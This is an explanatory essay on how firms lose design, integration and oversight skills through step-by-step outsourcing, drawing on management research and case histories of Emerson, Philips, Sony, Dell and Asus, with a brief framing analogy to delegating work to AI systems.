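# Incremental outsourcing that hollows out a firm, and what it suggests about delegation to AI

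## What it means for outsourcing to hollow out a firm

Outsourcing means buying from another firm work that a firm did, or could do, itself. Manufacturers buy components and sometimes finished products, and firms of every kind buy payroll, advertising and computing. Singh and Zack (2006) date IT outsourcing to the early 1950s and report tremendous growth after Kodak outsourced its own IT in 1989. Many firms outsource heavily and prosper, but others have found, once the work had moved elsewhere, that they could no longer design their products, fit the parts together or judge what they were buying. This loss is called hollowing out. It matters outside manufacturing too, because a person or an organisation can also hand work to an AI system one task at a time, and may then have to judge work that no person on their side still does.

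Bettis, Bradley and Hamel (1992) described the problem early, in *Outsourcing and industrial decline*. They observed that managers at many Western firms in competitive decline often treated outsourcing as a defensive operational measure and adopted it incrementally. They argued that each decision may make economic sense, while the series as a whole may amount to "the surrender of the business's capability to compete". They blamed only the improper use of outsourcing, and they presented this outcome as possible rather than certain.

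*Incompetence and outsourcing* (Gould, 1997) described the same progression and distinguished a firm's brand share from its manufacturing share. Brand share is the quantity or market share of product sold under the firm's name, and manufacturing share is the part of the market that the firm produces itself. Brand share can grow while manufacturing share shrinks to nothing, so a firm can lose its skills with little sign of it in its sales figures.

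Managers don't get much warning from the standard economic theory of outsourcing either. Under transaction cost economics, a firm should handle in-house the exchanges that would be costly or risky to conduct by contract, and buy the rest. Jay Barney, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How a Firm’s Capabilities Affect Boundary Decisions*, granted that the approach seems to work. But when managers asked him what part a firm's capabilities play in it, he answered "very little", which surprised them. A manager can therefore apply the theory correctly at every step without considering what the firm will still know how to do afterwards.

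### Design, integration and oversight

A firm that stops making a part eventually loses the ability to make it. How much that matters depends on whether the firm keeps three other abilities, and it can lose one of them without losing the rest. Design capability is the ability to turn what customers want into a plan for a working product or part. Integration capability is the ability to make separately produced parts work together as one product. Oversight capability is the ability to specify work done by others and to tell whether they did it well.

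Hewlett-Packard's Kittyhawk, a very small disk drive of the early 1990s, shows how a firm can separate integrating a product from designing its parts. In *Is the Make-Buy Decision Process a Core Competence?*, Fine and Whitney (1996) write that the company decided it could not afford to keep up with every element of disk drive technology. It contracted out the design of the motor, platters, heads, suspension arms and chips, and chose Citizen Watch of Japan to assemble the drive. It kept the overall requirements, the operating software and the system that controlled reading and writing. Fine and Whitney asked what would stop Citizen from bringing together the same suppliers and entering the business itself. Insiders mostly answered that Hewlett-Packard could look two years ahead, see what price and performance the market would demand, and turn that into engineering specifications. The company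 felt safe because it depended on others for knowledge of components but not of the system. Fine and Whitney were less sure, and left open who really had the knowledge to design the drive when each critical component came from a different company.

Some products are harder to integrate than others. A home stereo is a modular product, with simple, fixed connections that let engineers at different firms design the speakers and the CD player separately. An aircraft is the standard example of an integral product, whose parts share functions and have to fit one another from the start. Edward and Mary Ann Anderson, in The Systems Thinker's *Are Your Decisions Today Creating Your Future Competitors?*, point out that the cost of a product includes both its components and the work of putting them together. If the product is integral, a firm that knows less and less about the components may lose what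 it saved on them to higher integration costs.

A firm can lose the ability to oversee its suppliers while deliveries continue as usual. The Andersons report that an unnamed executive at a leading maker of personal computers said the company had at first been able to outsource its notebook computers efficiently. Three years later the technology had changed, and people inside the company no longer knew enough to tell whether a bid was competitive. They suspected the suppliers of colluding on price but could not check. This is a single secondhand remark, but it shows how a firm can keep a purchasing department that no longer knows enough to do its job.

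Specifying work also takes knowledge. A contact of Whitney's or Fine's in the machine tool industry described a customer who always demanded "impossible" accuracy, believing that this would bring the highest quality even if no supplier achieved that accuracy. Whitney and Fine thought the customer might do this because it had a lot of money, limited engineering skill, or both.

### Why the abilities fade

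People gain and keep much industrial skill only by doing the work, so when a firm hands the work to a supplier, the supplier's people get the practice. The German software company SAP left the installation of its systems at many North American clients to outside consultants, and the installations ran into serious trouble. According to the Andersons, SAP traced the trouble to the arrangement itself, since a company that took no part in the installations learned nothing from them that it could use to improve the product. Many of the problems eased after SAP's own staff joined the work.

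A firm can also lose knowledge it already has. Fine and Whitney note that knowledge is mainly in people's heads, and those people may leave in a badly planned round of job cuts or to profit from what they know at a new company. Relying on a supplier to keep the knowledge is risky too. Makers of manufacturing equipment, for example, go through severe business cycles, and their customers rarely control how much of the expertise needed to support old systems and design new ones is lost to cuts.

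Cohen and Levinthal (1990) give the most influential account of why a firm that no longer does the work has trouble recognising good work, though their subject is innovation. Their paper, *Absorptive Capacity*, is named for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. The paper argues that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, and it starts from the psychology of individual learning. People store new knowledge by linking it to concepts they already have, so those who know more learn more from the same exposure. In one experiment the paper cites, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal picked up LISP much more effectively than students who began with LISP. A firm gets this background knowledge from its own research and from production. Manufacturing experience lets its people see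 which new methods are worth having and how to introduce them.

Cohen and Levinthal thought a firm could buy the judgement back only to a limited extent by hiring experts or consultants. Much of the relevant knowledge is about the firm's own routines, needs and relationships, which newcomers learn only by working there. Keeping one or two specialists to follow outside developments may not be enough either, because the colleagues they inform need enough background to understand them.

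The argument has a harsher consequence, which Cohen and Levinthal called lockout. A firm that stops investing in its knowledge of a fast-moving field may never take in new developments there, however valuable these become. Its managers miss the signals that would have changed their minds about the field, and even if they do notice, catching up now costs more than staying in would have. The decision not to return can therefore be rational at every later date. Cohen and Levinthal noted the irony that a firm already needs some absorptive capacity to value it properly.

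*Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* reports that more than 10,000 publications cited the idea of absorptive capacity in its first twenty years. That popularity doesn't show that the idea applies to outsourcing. Cohen and Levinthal tested their model on what firms spend on research and development, not on firms that had given up production. Keeping work in-house also doesn't guarantee good judgement. Cohen and Levinthal warned that a firm that keeps getting better at what it already does may lose the variety of background that lets it see the merit of something different, and that a group that shares one specialised language may come to reject whatever it did not invent.

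These mechanisms matter to the claim about small steps because they make one step change the terms of the next. The Andersons explain that as a firm loses expertise, its own cost of making the component rises, which makes outsourcing look still more attractive. Managers who then compare the supplier's price with their own cost may be comparing them accurately, because the firm has become worse at the work, partly as a result of its earlier decisions. *The effect of learning on the make/buy decision* (2002) presents a mathematical model that includes learning both in making components and in integrating them, and it produces the same kind of trap, which depends on the path the firm took. The model shows that the trap can follow from plausible assumptions, but other evidence is needed to tell how many firms fall into it.

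### Dependence for capacity and dependence for knowledge

Outsourcing isn't always dangerous, and Fine and Whitney, two researchers at MIT, offered a way to tell the cases apart. Their best illustration is the half shaft, which connects the transmission of a front-wheel-drive car to a wheel. It is highly stressed, safety depends on it, and it contains a precisely made joint. A large American car firm made half shafts for itself and also sold them to American and Japanese competitors. The American customer supplied basic requirements, such as the torque and the mechanical connections. The Japanese customer also supplied a highly detailed set of tests that the design had to pass. It never told the supplier's engineers how to design the joint. But if a design failed a test, the customer's people became very "helpful", one of those engineers said. They led the supplier towards an answer they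 already knew was right, because they made similar shafts themselves.

Both customers bought the same kind of part from the same factory. The Japanese customer had what Fine and Whitney call dependence for capacity, which means it relied on a supplier for work it still knew how to do, to save time, money, space or management attention. The American customer had dependence for knowledge, which means it relied on the supplier for work it did not know how to do. The story shows that two purchases can look alike on an invoice even when only one of the buyers knows how to do the work. However, it comes from one engineer at the supplier, and Fine and Whitney do not report whether the American customer's shafts were any worse.

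Between the two conditions lies a range, which Fine and Whitney set out as a ladder of nine skills. Each further skill calls for more knowledge inside the buying firm:

1. identify qualified bidders
2. write a competent specification
3. evaluate the bids
4. verify that the item meets the specification
5. improve a bid
6. help the supplier technically
7. help the supplier operationally
8. improve the item after receiving it
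9. make the item in-house

Any buyer needs the first skills on the list. Without a competent specification, a competent supplier and some assurance that the supplier has met the specification, a firm doesn't know what it is getting. The later skills are those of a buyer like the Japanese car maker, which depends on its supplier only for capacity.

Fine and Whitney ask what else a firm must be able to do to keep the minimal skills, a difficult question that they call crucial. If people can learn to write and check specifications without ever making the item, a firm can safely give up the last rungs and save money. If checking draws on experience of making, the skills on the early rungs will weaken some years after the last rung has gone. Cohen and Levinthal's argument supports the second possibility. So do Fine and Whitney's interviews, in which they repeatedly heard that companies that build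 manufacturing equipment are also better at buying it, because they can state their needs and evaluate suppliers on capability and price. Neither source establishes how much a firm must make to keep the minimal skills. Fine and Whitney also ask whether a firm that gives up a capability can ever regain it.

The danger also depends on how cleanly the item separates from the rest of the product, a property they call decomposability. Combining decomposability with the two kinds of dependence gives four situations.

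| | Dependent for knowledge | Dependent for capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **The item separates cleanly** | A potential trap: suppliers know as much as the buyer or more, can obtain the same parts, and could supplant it | The best opportunity: the buyer understands the item, can plug it in, and can probably get it from several sources |
| **The item is integral to the product** | The worst situation: the buyer understands neither the item nor how to integrate it, and may fail through endless rework | Tolerable: the buyer knows how to integrate the item and may keep its advantage even if rivals can buy the same one |

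The trap in the upper left is easy to overlook because modularity normally counts as a reason to outsource. A clean connection makes an item easier to specify and check, but it also makes the item easier for everyone else to buy. IBM chose a modular design for its personal computer and took the microprocessor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. Competitors such as Compaq and Dell could then buy the two parts that were hardest to copy, and by the time the Andersons wrote, IBM was only the third-largest maker in an industry it had created. IBM lost its position even though it kept its integration capability, since its engineers still knew how to put a computer together, so not every outsourcing failure should count as hollowing out.

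Fine and Whitney called their views "somewhat speculative", an attempt to put structure on a wide variety of anecdotes, and that caution is warranted. Their framework sorts cases but doesn't predict how often each outcome occurs. Items can also move between cells, because a part that is easily separated in one generation of a technology may become integral in the next.

### The case for buying

Fine and Whitney list many drawbacks to making everything in-house, too. The assets may cost too much for the return they bring, or require more capital than the firm has. Managing many different activities takes many different skills. An internal supplier with a guaranteed customer can grow complacent about cost and quality. A technology the firm bought at great expense because it was critical may become obsolete when someone else makes a breakthrough. Skills that once set a firm apart can become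 habits it cannot break.

James Brian Quinn and Frederick Hilmer argued for outsourcing in *Strategic Outsourcing*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 1994. They advised managers to concentrate a firm's resources on a few "core competencies", activities in which it can be the best and offer customers something unique, and to outsource other activities for which it has neither a critical strategic need nor special capabilities. They argued that the firm would then earn more on its investments, be harder for competitors to attack where it is strong, and respond faster when markets change. Perhaps the greatest benefit, in their view, is that the firm can make full use of suppliers' investments, innovations and professional skills, which would be too expensive or impossible to duplicate. Their leading example was Nike, which outsourced all of its shoe production, made only key technical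 components of its Nike Air system, and focused on research, marketing and distribution. Over most of a decade, Nike grew by 20 percent a year and earned its shareholders a 31 percent return on equity.

Quinn applied the argument to knowledge in a later article in the same journal, *Strategic Outsourcing: Leveraging Knowledge Capabilities*. He argued that a specialist supplier serves many customers, invests more in software and training, and can pay for better people than an ordinary firm's staff group, so it should know more and innovate more. If that is right, learning by doing is a reason to outsource, because the work goes to whoever learns most from it. The argument is strong when the buyer can tell a good specialist from a poor one and use what the specialist delivers, but in cases of hollowing out the buyer may lack those abilities. Nike kept its research in-house and stationed its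 own people with its foreign suppliers.

Quinn and Hilmer wrote that common sense and theory suggest a clear "no" in most cases to outsourcing everything outside the core. They wanted managers to decide strategically what to keep, not "in a short-term or ad hoc fashion". This is close to the view of Bettis, Bradley and Hamel, who criticized managers for deciding one item at a time. The harder disagreement is over what a firm must keep doing to remain a competent buyer of the rest.

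A firm might avoid being hollowed out by continuing to do a small share of the work itself. Standard economic and learning models predict that a firm should usually outsource all of an activity or none of it, but Anderson, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Systems Integration and the Dynamics of Partial Outsourcing*, point to evidence that many firms split the work even where the usual exceptions do not apply. The Andersons recommend splitting it to preserve knowledge, because making a small share in-house can teach a firm enough to integrate the rest and bargain over its price, as Toyota did with some of its electronics. Whether a firm can afford this depends on the fixed costs. Keeping a few programmers is cheap, because most of the cost of software rises with the number of people writing it. A semiconductor plant costs several billion dollars however few chips it makes, so no firm will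 build one just to maintain its skills.

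## Emerson Radio, Philips and Sony

Several famous consumer electronics brands outlived their factories, so the industry's company histories show what can happen over decades of outsourcing. In *An evolutionary stage model of outsourcing and competence destruction*, Kotabe, Mol and Ketkar (2008) used about fifty sources to follow Emerson Radio of the United States, Philips of the Netherlands and Sony of Japan from 1954 to 2007. They wanted to explain how outsourcing could damage a firm's competence, which they thought earlier research had not explained in general terms.

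All three firms had the same problem at the start, since their factories at home were no longer competitive. From what the firms did about it, Kotabe and colleagues built a model with four stages:

1. the firm opens plants of its own abroad
2. it transfers the work to independent operators
3. it grows more and more dependent on its suppliers
4. it leaves the industry or cuts back its outsourcing

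Opening a plant abroad isn't outsourcing, because the firm still owns the plant and employs its workers. But it can make outsourcing easier, since production is already far from the engineers at home. Kotabe and colleagues say a vicious cycle may follow under certain conditions, much like the trap the Andersons described.

### Emerson

The Emerson name first appeared on phonographs and records in 1915, and the company moved into radio in the 1920s. According to Halasz's *Emerson Radio Corp*, the company held one-sixth of the American radio market by 1942. It added televisions in 1947, towards the cheaper end of the market, and did well until almost every household that wanted a set had one. In fiscal 1956 it earned only $84,852 on sales of $73.9 million. It recovered by cutting costs and moving nearly all its manufacturing into one larger plant in Jersey City. National Union Electric, a diversified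 manufacturer, bought it in 1965 for about $62 million.

Under its new owner, Emerson lost about $27 million between 1967 and 1971, apparently because it sold too little to cover its fixed costs. In 1970 National Union contracted out production of Emerson's televisions and some of its other products to Admiral, another American maker, and laid off 1,800 people. Emerson kept design, engineering and marketing. In late 1972 National Union announced that Emerson would stop distributing home entertainment products.

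Emerson's case is hard to read as hollowing out. The losses began about three years before the Admiral contract, and a firm whose factory is too big for its sales has an obvious reason to use another firm's. Emerson gave up the business only two years after the contract, which left its designers little time to lose their skills.

The Emerson that lost $27 million around 1970 and the Emerson that went bankrupt in 1993 were different companies, so a history that connects them follows a brand rather than a single firm. In 1973 Major Electronics of Brooklyn bought a licence to sell products under the Emerson name. Melvin Lane had founded Major in 1948, and it originally made children's phonographs. It renamed itself Emerson Radio Corp. in 1977, and its 1995 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission still listed Major Electronics as its former name (Emerson Radio, 1995). Emerson Radio's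 *About Us* page gives 1948 as the founding year.

Major had begun importing cheap radios in 1971, and by 1975 it made only portable phonographs itself. In 1978 it still assembled products in New Jersey and California, but about 60 percent of the components came from the Far East. Two years later it dropped the phonographs, its last American-made line, because labour costs had made them unprofitable. By then its strategy was to have suppliers, mainly in Taiwan and South Korea, imitate Sony and Panasonic products, and to sell the imitations at a lower price. The company's president, Stephen Lane, told Forbes in 1981 that most of its profits came from "controlling overhead and purchasing".

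In 1983 Emerson Radio started selling Emerson televisions again, buying them from Goldstar, the Korean firm later called LG. Kotabe and colleagues found that by 1984 the company could design only audio products. Televisions and video recorders, which it could not design, made up two-thirds of its sales in fiscal 1985.

That is a clear case of dependence for knowledge, but it isn't clearly a case of lost knowledge. The new company apparently had no skill in television design to lose, since Major had specialised in phonographs, stereos and radios, and the engineers behind the old Emerson televisions had worked for National Union.

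The arrangement also worked for years. Sales grew from $11.5 million in fiscal 1975 to $357.5 million in fiscal 1985, and later peaked at $891.4 million. But net income fell from about 5 percent of sales in fiscal 1984 to little more than 1 percent when sales peaked. A company that adds little of its own to what it sells might well see its margins shrink like this, although price competition in cheap electronics could have the same effect.

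The new Emerson filed for bankruptcy in October 1993, after two years in default on $223 million of debt. Halasz describes two disasters behind the bankruptcy, the recession that began in 1990 and a move into personal computers that eventually lost $150 million. Outsourcing may have contributed if it left Emerson with too few people who understood computers to judge that move well, but nothing in Halasz's account shows this. A company with its own factories could also have borrowed too much and entered the wrong market.

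Emerson left bankruptcy after four months and then handed more of its business to other companies. In 1995 it licensed a trading company, Otake, to make certain video products under its brands and licensed Wal-Mart to sell them. Its sales fell from $654.7 million to $245.7 million in a year, and in return it received about $4 million a year in royalties. By 1999 it had 112 employees, and Wal-Mart and Target bought about three-quarters of its goods. By 2001 Emerson had little to bargain with besides its name. From that year the Japanese company Funai made all the Emerson electronics that Wal-Mart sold, according to Stereophile's *Emerson Radio Corp. and Adcom LLC Announce Joint Venture*.

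### How American radio and television making went to Japan

Fine and Whitney give an often repeated account of the whole American industry, in which outsourcing came first. After the Second World War, they write, American companies outsourced circuit board stuffing (putting electronic components onto the boards) to Japanese firms. The Japanese firms used what they learned from assembly to develop components and then complete products. Between the 1950s and the 1970s they took over transistor radios, then black-and-white televisions, then colour televisions, and eventually replaced their American customers. Matsushita also developed essential technology for attaching components to the boards. By 1996 it was selling this technology to others, and few if any firms could match it.

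Figures from the time support part of this story. Television Digest (1963) reported industry estimates that imports made up 68 percent of American transistor radio sales the year before, with Japanese-made sets alone at 63 percent. American demand, and sometimes American brands, helped build up the Japanese factories. Realtone made radios in Japan mainly for the American market, and its president said it had become the country's third-largest producer.

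The claim that every one of these losses began with circuit boards is much stronger than the evidence for it. Fine and Whitney mention the history in passing, refer readers to another book, and name no American company that followed the whole path. The old Emerson gave its television production to another American firm after years of losses, so it didn't follow that path.

The union that represented Emerson's factory workers blamed Japanese competitors rather than outsourcing. Television Digest (1971) reported that the union was suing Japanese television makers for $68 million, alleging that a conspiracy to take over the American market had cost its members their jobs. National Union Electric, Emerson's former owner, brought a similar case together with Zenith, an American television maker. CaseBriefsCo's *Zenith Radio Corp. v. Matsushita Electric Industrial Co., Ltd* lists 21 defendants,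 including Japanese manufacturers and Japanese-controlled American firms. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Dump’ Suit Against Japan Firms Killed* reported that the case ended in 1987, when the Supreme Court refused without comment to revive it.

The companies had alleged an illegal conspiracy, so their defeat doesn't settle how much harm ordinary low-priced imports did. Japanese shipments of colour sets to the United States were 46 percent higher in the first quarter of 1971 than a year earlier, according to Television Digest (1971), despite an official finding that Japanese makers were dumping televisions, or selling them abroad at unfairly low prices.

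Not all production ended up in Japan. Television Digest (1994) reported that American assembly accounted for a low of 41.4 percent of the country's colour television supply, while production in Mexico was growing. Foreign companies had also bought American brands outright. Philips, for example, owned Magnavox, which the same issue ranked second in non-projection sets.

### Philips

Philips adopted a make-or-buy policy in 1980, and buying a product from another firm became a regular alternative to making it. Kotabe and colleagues report that Philips bought video recorders from outside and later bought a DVD player from Toshiba. Marantz, an audio company in the Philips group, sold its own versions. These purchases look like a retreat by one of the most inventive companies in the industry, which had developed the compact disc with Sony.

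These purchases don't by themselves show that Philips had forgotten how to do the work. Philips had launched its own video cassette format, Video 2000, which lost to the Japanese format VHS. A company that loses a format contest has good reason to buy machines from the winners, however able its engineers are. Philips must also have known about optical discs when it bought the DVD player. It may have depended on Toshiba for capacity, or for a product that was ready sooner, rather than for knowledge. To find out, one would need to know which skills on Fine and Whitney's ladder Philips still had for DVD players.

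Philips eventually left the television business. In 2012 it moved the business into a joint venture, TP Vision, in which the contract manufacturer TPV held 70 percent, and two years later it sold TPV the rest. The Philips name is still on televisions in 2026, but Philips itself is now a health technology company. In consumer electronics, it reached the last stage of the model. But medical equipment had been part of its business for most of its history, so the exit can be seen either as the loss of an industry or as a decision to put money and people elsewhere.

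### Sony

In the 1990s Sony seemed unlikely to be hollowed out. Fine and Whitney used it as an example of Japanese companies that bought many of their components but made much of their own production equipment. One Japanese engineer summed up the attitude as "You learn by trying, not by buying." Sony's robots assembled video cameras and other delicate products, and the company also sold the robots to other manufacturers.

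Sony then sold plants to Solectron, an American contract manufacturer. After a heavy loss in early 2003, Sony brought part of its production back in-house. Kotabe and colleagues treat such reversals as a response to lost competence. This episode is the most useful in their study because a company that pays to bring work back presumably thinks it gave up something valuable.

The loss is weaker evidence, because it came only a few years after the sale of the plants, and a company as large as Sony can lose money in a quarter for many reasons, from weak demand to a late move into a new type of product. The return to in-house production also doesn't settle Fine and Whitney's question of whether a firm can regain a capability it has given up, because Sony had kept other factories and the people who ran them.

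More than two decades later, Sony is giving up control of the whole business. Sony (2026) announced binding agreements with TCL, a Chinese television maker, to form BRAVIA Inc., with TCL owning 51 percent and Sony 49 percent. The new company will take over development, design, manufacturing, sales and customer service for Sony's televisions, projectors and home audio equipment. Sony expects it to start work in April 2027 if regulators approve. TCL will also acquire all of Sony's manufacturing subsidiary in Malaysia, and the companies are discussing Sony's stake in a second manufacturing subsidiary, in Shanghai. Sony valued the businesses and the Malaysian subsidiary at about 102.8 billion yen, and TCL expects to pay about 75.4 billion yen for its share. The plan was unchanged at the end of August, according to the Korean news report *TCL, 소니와 손잡고 ‘삼성 20년 왕좌’ 노린다* (박, 2026).

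Display Daily's *Sony Cedes TV Operations to TCL, Retains Bravia Brand* presents the deal as the end of Sony as a fully integrated television maker. It is less clear that Sony needed the deal because it no longer knew how to make a good television. *Sony-TCL TV joint venture* (Kumar, 2026) cites estimates by the research firm Omdia that Sony had only about 1.7 percent of world television shipments but 4.2 percent of revenue. Among sets that cost $2,500 or more, it ranked third, with 15.7 percent of sales by value. Sony will also contribute its image processing and audio technology to the venture. This evidence suggests that Sony could still design expensive sets but sold too few of them. TCL had 14.9 percent of world shipments in the first half of 2026 and can make everything from the display panel to the finished set.

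Sony's people and knowledge will also move with the work. The new company will have its headquarters in a Sony building in Tokyo, and its chief executive will come from Sony. Unlike a firm in the stage model, which outsources in small steps, Sony is handing over design and production together, in a single negotiated sale, while it still has something to sell. The new company, which TCL will control, will design televisions that carry Sony's name, and in ten years Sony, as a minority owner, may have few engineers of its own who can judge them.

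Sony has also exited businesses other than television. Knight, in *TCL will take over Sony's home entertainment division, including Bravia TV line*, lists Vaio computers in 2014, lithium-ion batteries, which Sony sold to Murata in 2017, and Blu-ray discs in 2025. These exits could mean that Sony is losing its skills one after another, or that it sells whatever no longer earns enough.

### Cause, symptom or managed exit

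Kotabe and colleagues chose firms in which the pattern was obvious, so their study can show how a decline may unfold but not how often outsourcing leads to one. A more serious problem is that, by their own account, all three firms had lost their competitiveness in manufacturing at home before they moved production, so they might have declined anyway. Outsourcing may still have made things worse by giving suppliers the practice that the firms needed to catch up. The three histories can't establish this, because they provide no way to separate the skill a firm lost after it outsourced from the weakness that made it outsource.

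The model is also difficult to disprove. Its last stage covers both firms that leave the industry and firms that cut back their outsourcing, so both collapse and recovery fit it. A firm that stayed healthy while outsourcing nearly everything would be evidence against it, and the new Emerson did this for most of the 1980s. Defenders could answer that the damage took time to appear, but without a limit on the delay, that answer would fit almost any history. In a later article, *Outsourcing and its implications for market success*, Kotabe, Mol and colleagues argue that outsourcing can raise a firm's market share up to a point and lower it beyond that, which is consistent with both the good years and the bad ones.

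Some of these firms may have been leaving the business on purpose. If managers expect a product to stop making money, they can sensibly stop investing in the skills behind it, buy what they need from outside and sell the brand while it is still worth something. National Union did much of this with Emerson between 1970 and 1973. A planned exit can look the same as hollowing out, because in both cases the factory closes first and the engineers leave later. The difference is whether the managers understood what they were giving up, and published company histories seldom record that.

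Zenith offers a rough comparison with a firm that kept its factories. It still made its own televisions when it sued its Japanese competitors, and it went on making them into the 1990s, but it did not stay independent. In 1995 LG, which had supplied Emerson's televisions under the name Goldstar, bought control of Zenith, and in 1999 Zenith filed for bankruptcy. One firm can't settle the question, but Zenith's history makes it harder to argue that Emerson would have survived as a television maker if National Union had kept the Jersey City plant open.

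## Dell and Asus, Motorola and BenQ: contract manufacturers that became competitors

Goldstar made televisions for Emerson to sell before it became a major brand itself, as LG. Clayton Christensen, the Harvard Business School professor known for the theory of disruptive innovation, told one of the best-known stories about outsourcing, in which the Taiwanese supplier Asus also came to compete with its customer, the American computer maker Dell.

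*American corporate management* quotes one of his versions. Asus starts by making simple circuit boards for Dell's computers. It then offers to make the motherboard, the main board that connects all the other parts, for 20 percent less. Dell agrees because its revenue stays the same and its profit rises. Asus next offers to assemble the computers, then to manage the supply chain, then to design the computers, and Dell accepts each time for the same reason. Asus then offers Best Buy and other retailers computers under their own brand or any other for 20 percent less.

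Anjoran's *How To Cooperate With Your Chinese Supplier, Part 7* quotes a later version of Christensen's story with a different ending. By then Dell has handed Asus everything in its personal computer business except the brand, and Dell's return on net assets is very high because it has so few assets left. In 2005 Asus announces its own computer brand. According to Disruptor League's *Clayton Christensen* (2011), Christensen told a conference audience that the outsourcing had ultimately led to the liquidation of Dell's business model.

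The story of Dell and Asus neatly illustrates what Bettis, Bradley and Hamel had warned about, because Dell's managers do nothing foolish at any step in it. But parts of the story are wrong, and others have little or no documentation.

### Checking the story

*Taiwan's PC Industry, 1976–2010* (Yu and Shih, 2014), which draws on 68 interviews and Taiwan's business press, gives a different account of Asus. Four engineers from Acer, another Taiwanese computer company, founded Asus in 1989 to design high-end motherboards. They designed a board for Intel's 486 processor from technical data, without a prototype of the chip. When they took the board to Intel's office in Taiwan for testing, it worked, and they helped Intel find the faults in its own design. Asus therefore didn't need to spend years making Dell's simpler boards to learn how to design a motherboard.

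The date given for the Asus brand is also wrong. Asus began selling laptops under its own name in 1997, and by 2004 it was the fifth-largest brand in Eastern Europe. According to Philstar's *Asus keen on No. 2 spot* (2005), it ranked fourth among notebook brands in the Philippines in 2004, three years after its distributor entered that market. In 2005 an Asus executive told ecoustics that nearly 60 percent of the notebooks Asus had made a year earlier were contract work, which suggests about 40 percent already carried its own name.

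Dell used several companies to make its notebooks, and Asus may not have been one of them. Yu and Shih name two other Taiwanese companies, Compal and Quanta, as Dell's leading contract manufacturers. Dell once kept consultants at Compal for more than eighteen months. It also bought from Acer, but mostly cheap models, because the big brands feared that Acer would copy their most advanced designs. Hilmola, Helo and Holweg add Wistron in *On the Outsourcing Dynamics in the Electronics Sector*. When Dell wanted to move quickly to Intel's Pentium processor in the mid-1990s, it bought the motherboards from Intel.

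Asus probably did some work for Dell. TechPowerUp's *Asustek forced to spinoff its notebook brand* (2007) reported that Dell was pressing Asus to separate from its notebook brand, which makes sense only if Dell was a customer. But Yu and Shih, who discuss Asus at length, never describe it as Dell's supplier, and they mention none of the meetings at which Asus supposedly took over one task after another. Christensen may have had a private source for these meetings, or he may have merged the histories of several suppliers into a story about one.

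The offer to assemble whole computers for 20 percent less is puzzling too. Curry and Kenney (1999), in *Beating the Clock*, put the direct labour in final assembly at generally less than 5 percent of a PC's total cost. Dell's workers put the hardware together in about 10 minutes of a four-hour process that was mostly testing. Cutting this labour cost by a fifth would have saved Dell at most about 1 percent of the cost of a computer. Any larger saving had to come from components, overheads or the factory itself.

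Dell also kept factories for longer than the later version implies. A reader's comment on theodp's post *Why Amazon Can't Manufacture a Kindle In the US* quotes an October 2009 newspaper report that Dell would close its North Carolina plant, which employed 905 people, by January 2010.

Christensen's claim that Dell lost knowledge is better supported. According to Yu and Shih, Dell often invested very little in mechanical and electronic research and relied on contract manufacturers to design its next laptops. Kawakami (2012), in *Innovating Global Value Chains*, traced how design moved from the computer brands to their Taiwanese suppliers. The brands began to outsource product development in the late 1990s, but the leading ones still helped Intel find faults in its new chips. The work was slow, but it let them learn about each chip before anyone else. After the mid-2000s they left this work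 to their suppliers, and Intel began giving the suppliers technical information almost as early as it gave it to the brands. The suppliers then built prototypes, and the brands chose among them. Kawakami concluded that the brands had come to rely partly on their suppliers even for new product ideas.

This looks like hollowing out in small steps, spread over several suppliers and about a decade. But some of the lost knowledge had become less valuable. From the late 1990s Intel sold ready-made modules that solved many of the electrical problems of building a notebook, so newcomers no longer needed the engineering skill that Toshiba and other Japanese firms had spent years developing.

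### How Asus became a rival

Asus lost contract customers because it sold laptops under its own name. In 2005 it shipped 3.8 million laptops, 2.3 million of them for other brands. In 2006 it shipped 5.3 million, but only 2.5 million for other brands, so sales under its own name almost doubled. According to Yu and Shih, its two largest contract customers, Sony and Apple, worried that Asus laptops would outsell theirs. Sony gave Asus only one model to make in 2006, and Apple announced that it would end the partnership by 2007.

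In July 2007 Asus announced that it would move its contract manufacturing into a subsidiary called Pegatron, and it completed the separation in January 2008. TechPowerUp had reported in March 2007 that Dell wanted a separation by early 2008 and would otherwise hire another company. The timing matches that deadline, but the report was unconfirmed, and the loss of orders from Sony and Apple would have been reason enough for the separation.

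In 2007 Asus also launched its first netbook, the Eee PC, a small and very cheap laptop. Kawakami describes it as a new combination of existing components, which Asus sold under its own brand in a market that Intel and Microsoft had tightly controlled. Microsoft was reluctant to supply Windows at a low enough price, so Asus provided its own operating system. Yu and Shih write that Asus relied heavily on technical skills from its manufacturing business. Asus had gained these skills from making its own products as well as from contract work. They don't trace any of the skills to Dell.

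The netbook got Asus into Best Buy, which had not carried its products before, as well as Amazon and Macy's. Christensen's first ending is therefore partly right, although Asus sold an unusual product under its own name rather than a cheaper version of Dell's computers that retailers could sell under any name they liked. A Datamation columnist guessed in *The Most Hated Company in the PC Industry* that Dell's answer to the Eee PC would be 10 percent better and probably cost five times as much. By March 2010, when Copeland interviewed the Asus chairman for *How to build your own $23 billion company*, Asus was openly trying to take business from Dell.

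### How Dell fared

Dell's business model was not liquidated in any ordinary sense. Dell was the world's twelfth-largest PC seller in 1990, the fifth-largest in 1997 and the largest in 2001, and it still led in early 2003. HP overtook it in late 2006, but HP is a poor example of the benefits of keeping work in-house, since it had outsourced its entire laptop operation around 1999. Dell went private in 2013, bought the storage company EMC in 2016 and returned to the stock market in 2018. Through 2025 it remained the third-largest PC maker, behind Lenovo and HP and well ahead of Asus. In 2026 it still sells computers under its own name, along with servers and storage.

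Yu and Shih agree that outsourcing had hollowed out Dell and HP, but argue that such companies could go on dominating the industry because they gained bargaining power over their suppliers even as they lost technical knowledge. Intel's 1995 standard made motherboards, cases and power supplies interchangeable, and nearly every PC ran Windows on an Intel chip, so a brand could replace one manufacturer with another quickly and cheaply. The suppliers also had fewer customers to choose from, because many European and Japanese computer makers that had resisted outsourcing could not match the Americans' costs and left the business.

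The remaining brands used this power to push prices down. They concentrated their orders on one supplier for a year or two, which pushed it to build more capacity, and then moved the orders elsewhere. This left the industry with too many factories, and prices fell further. HP ran online auctions in which suppliers bid against one another, and sometimes used the result as the starting point for more bargaining. In 2003 Asus refused to fill all the orders from an earlier auction, in which it had reportedly bid $7 to $10 less per motherboard than the average cost of making one.

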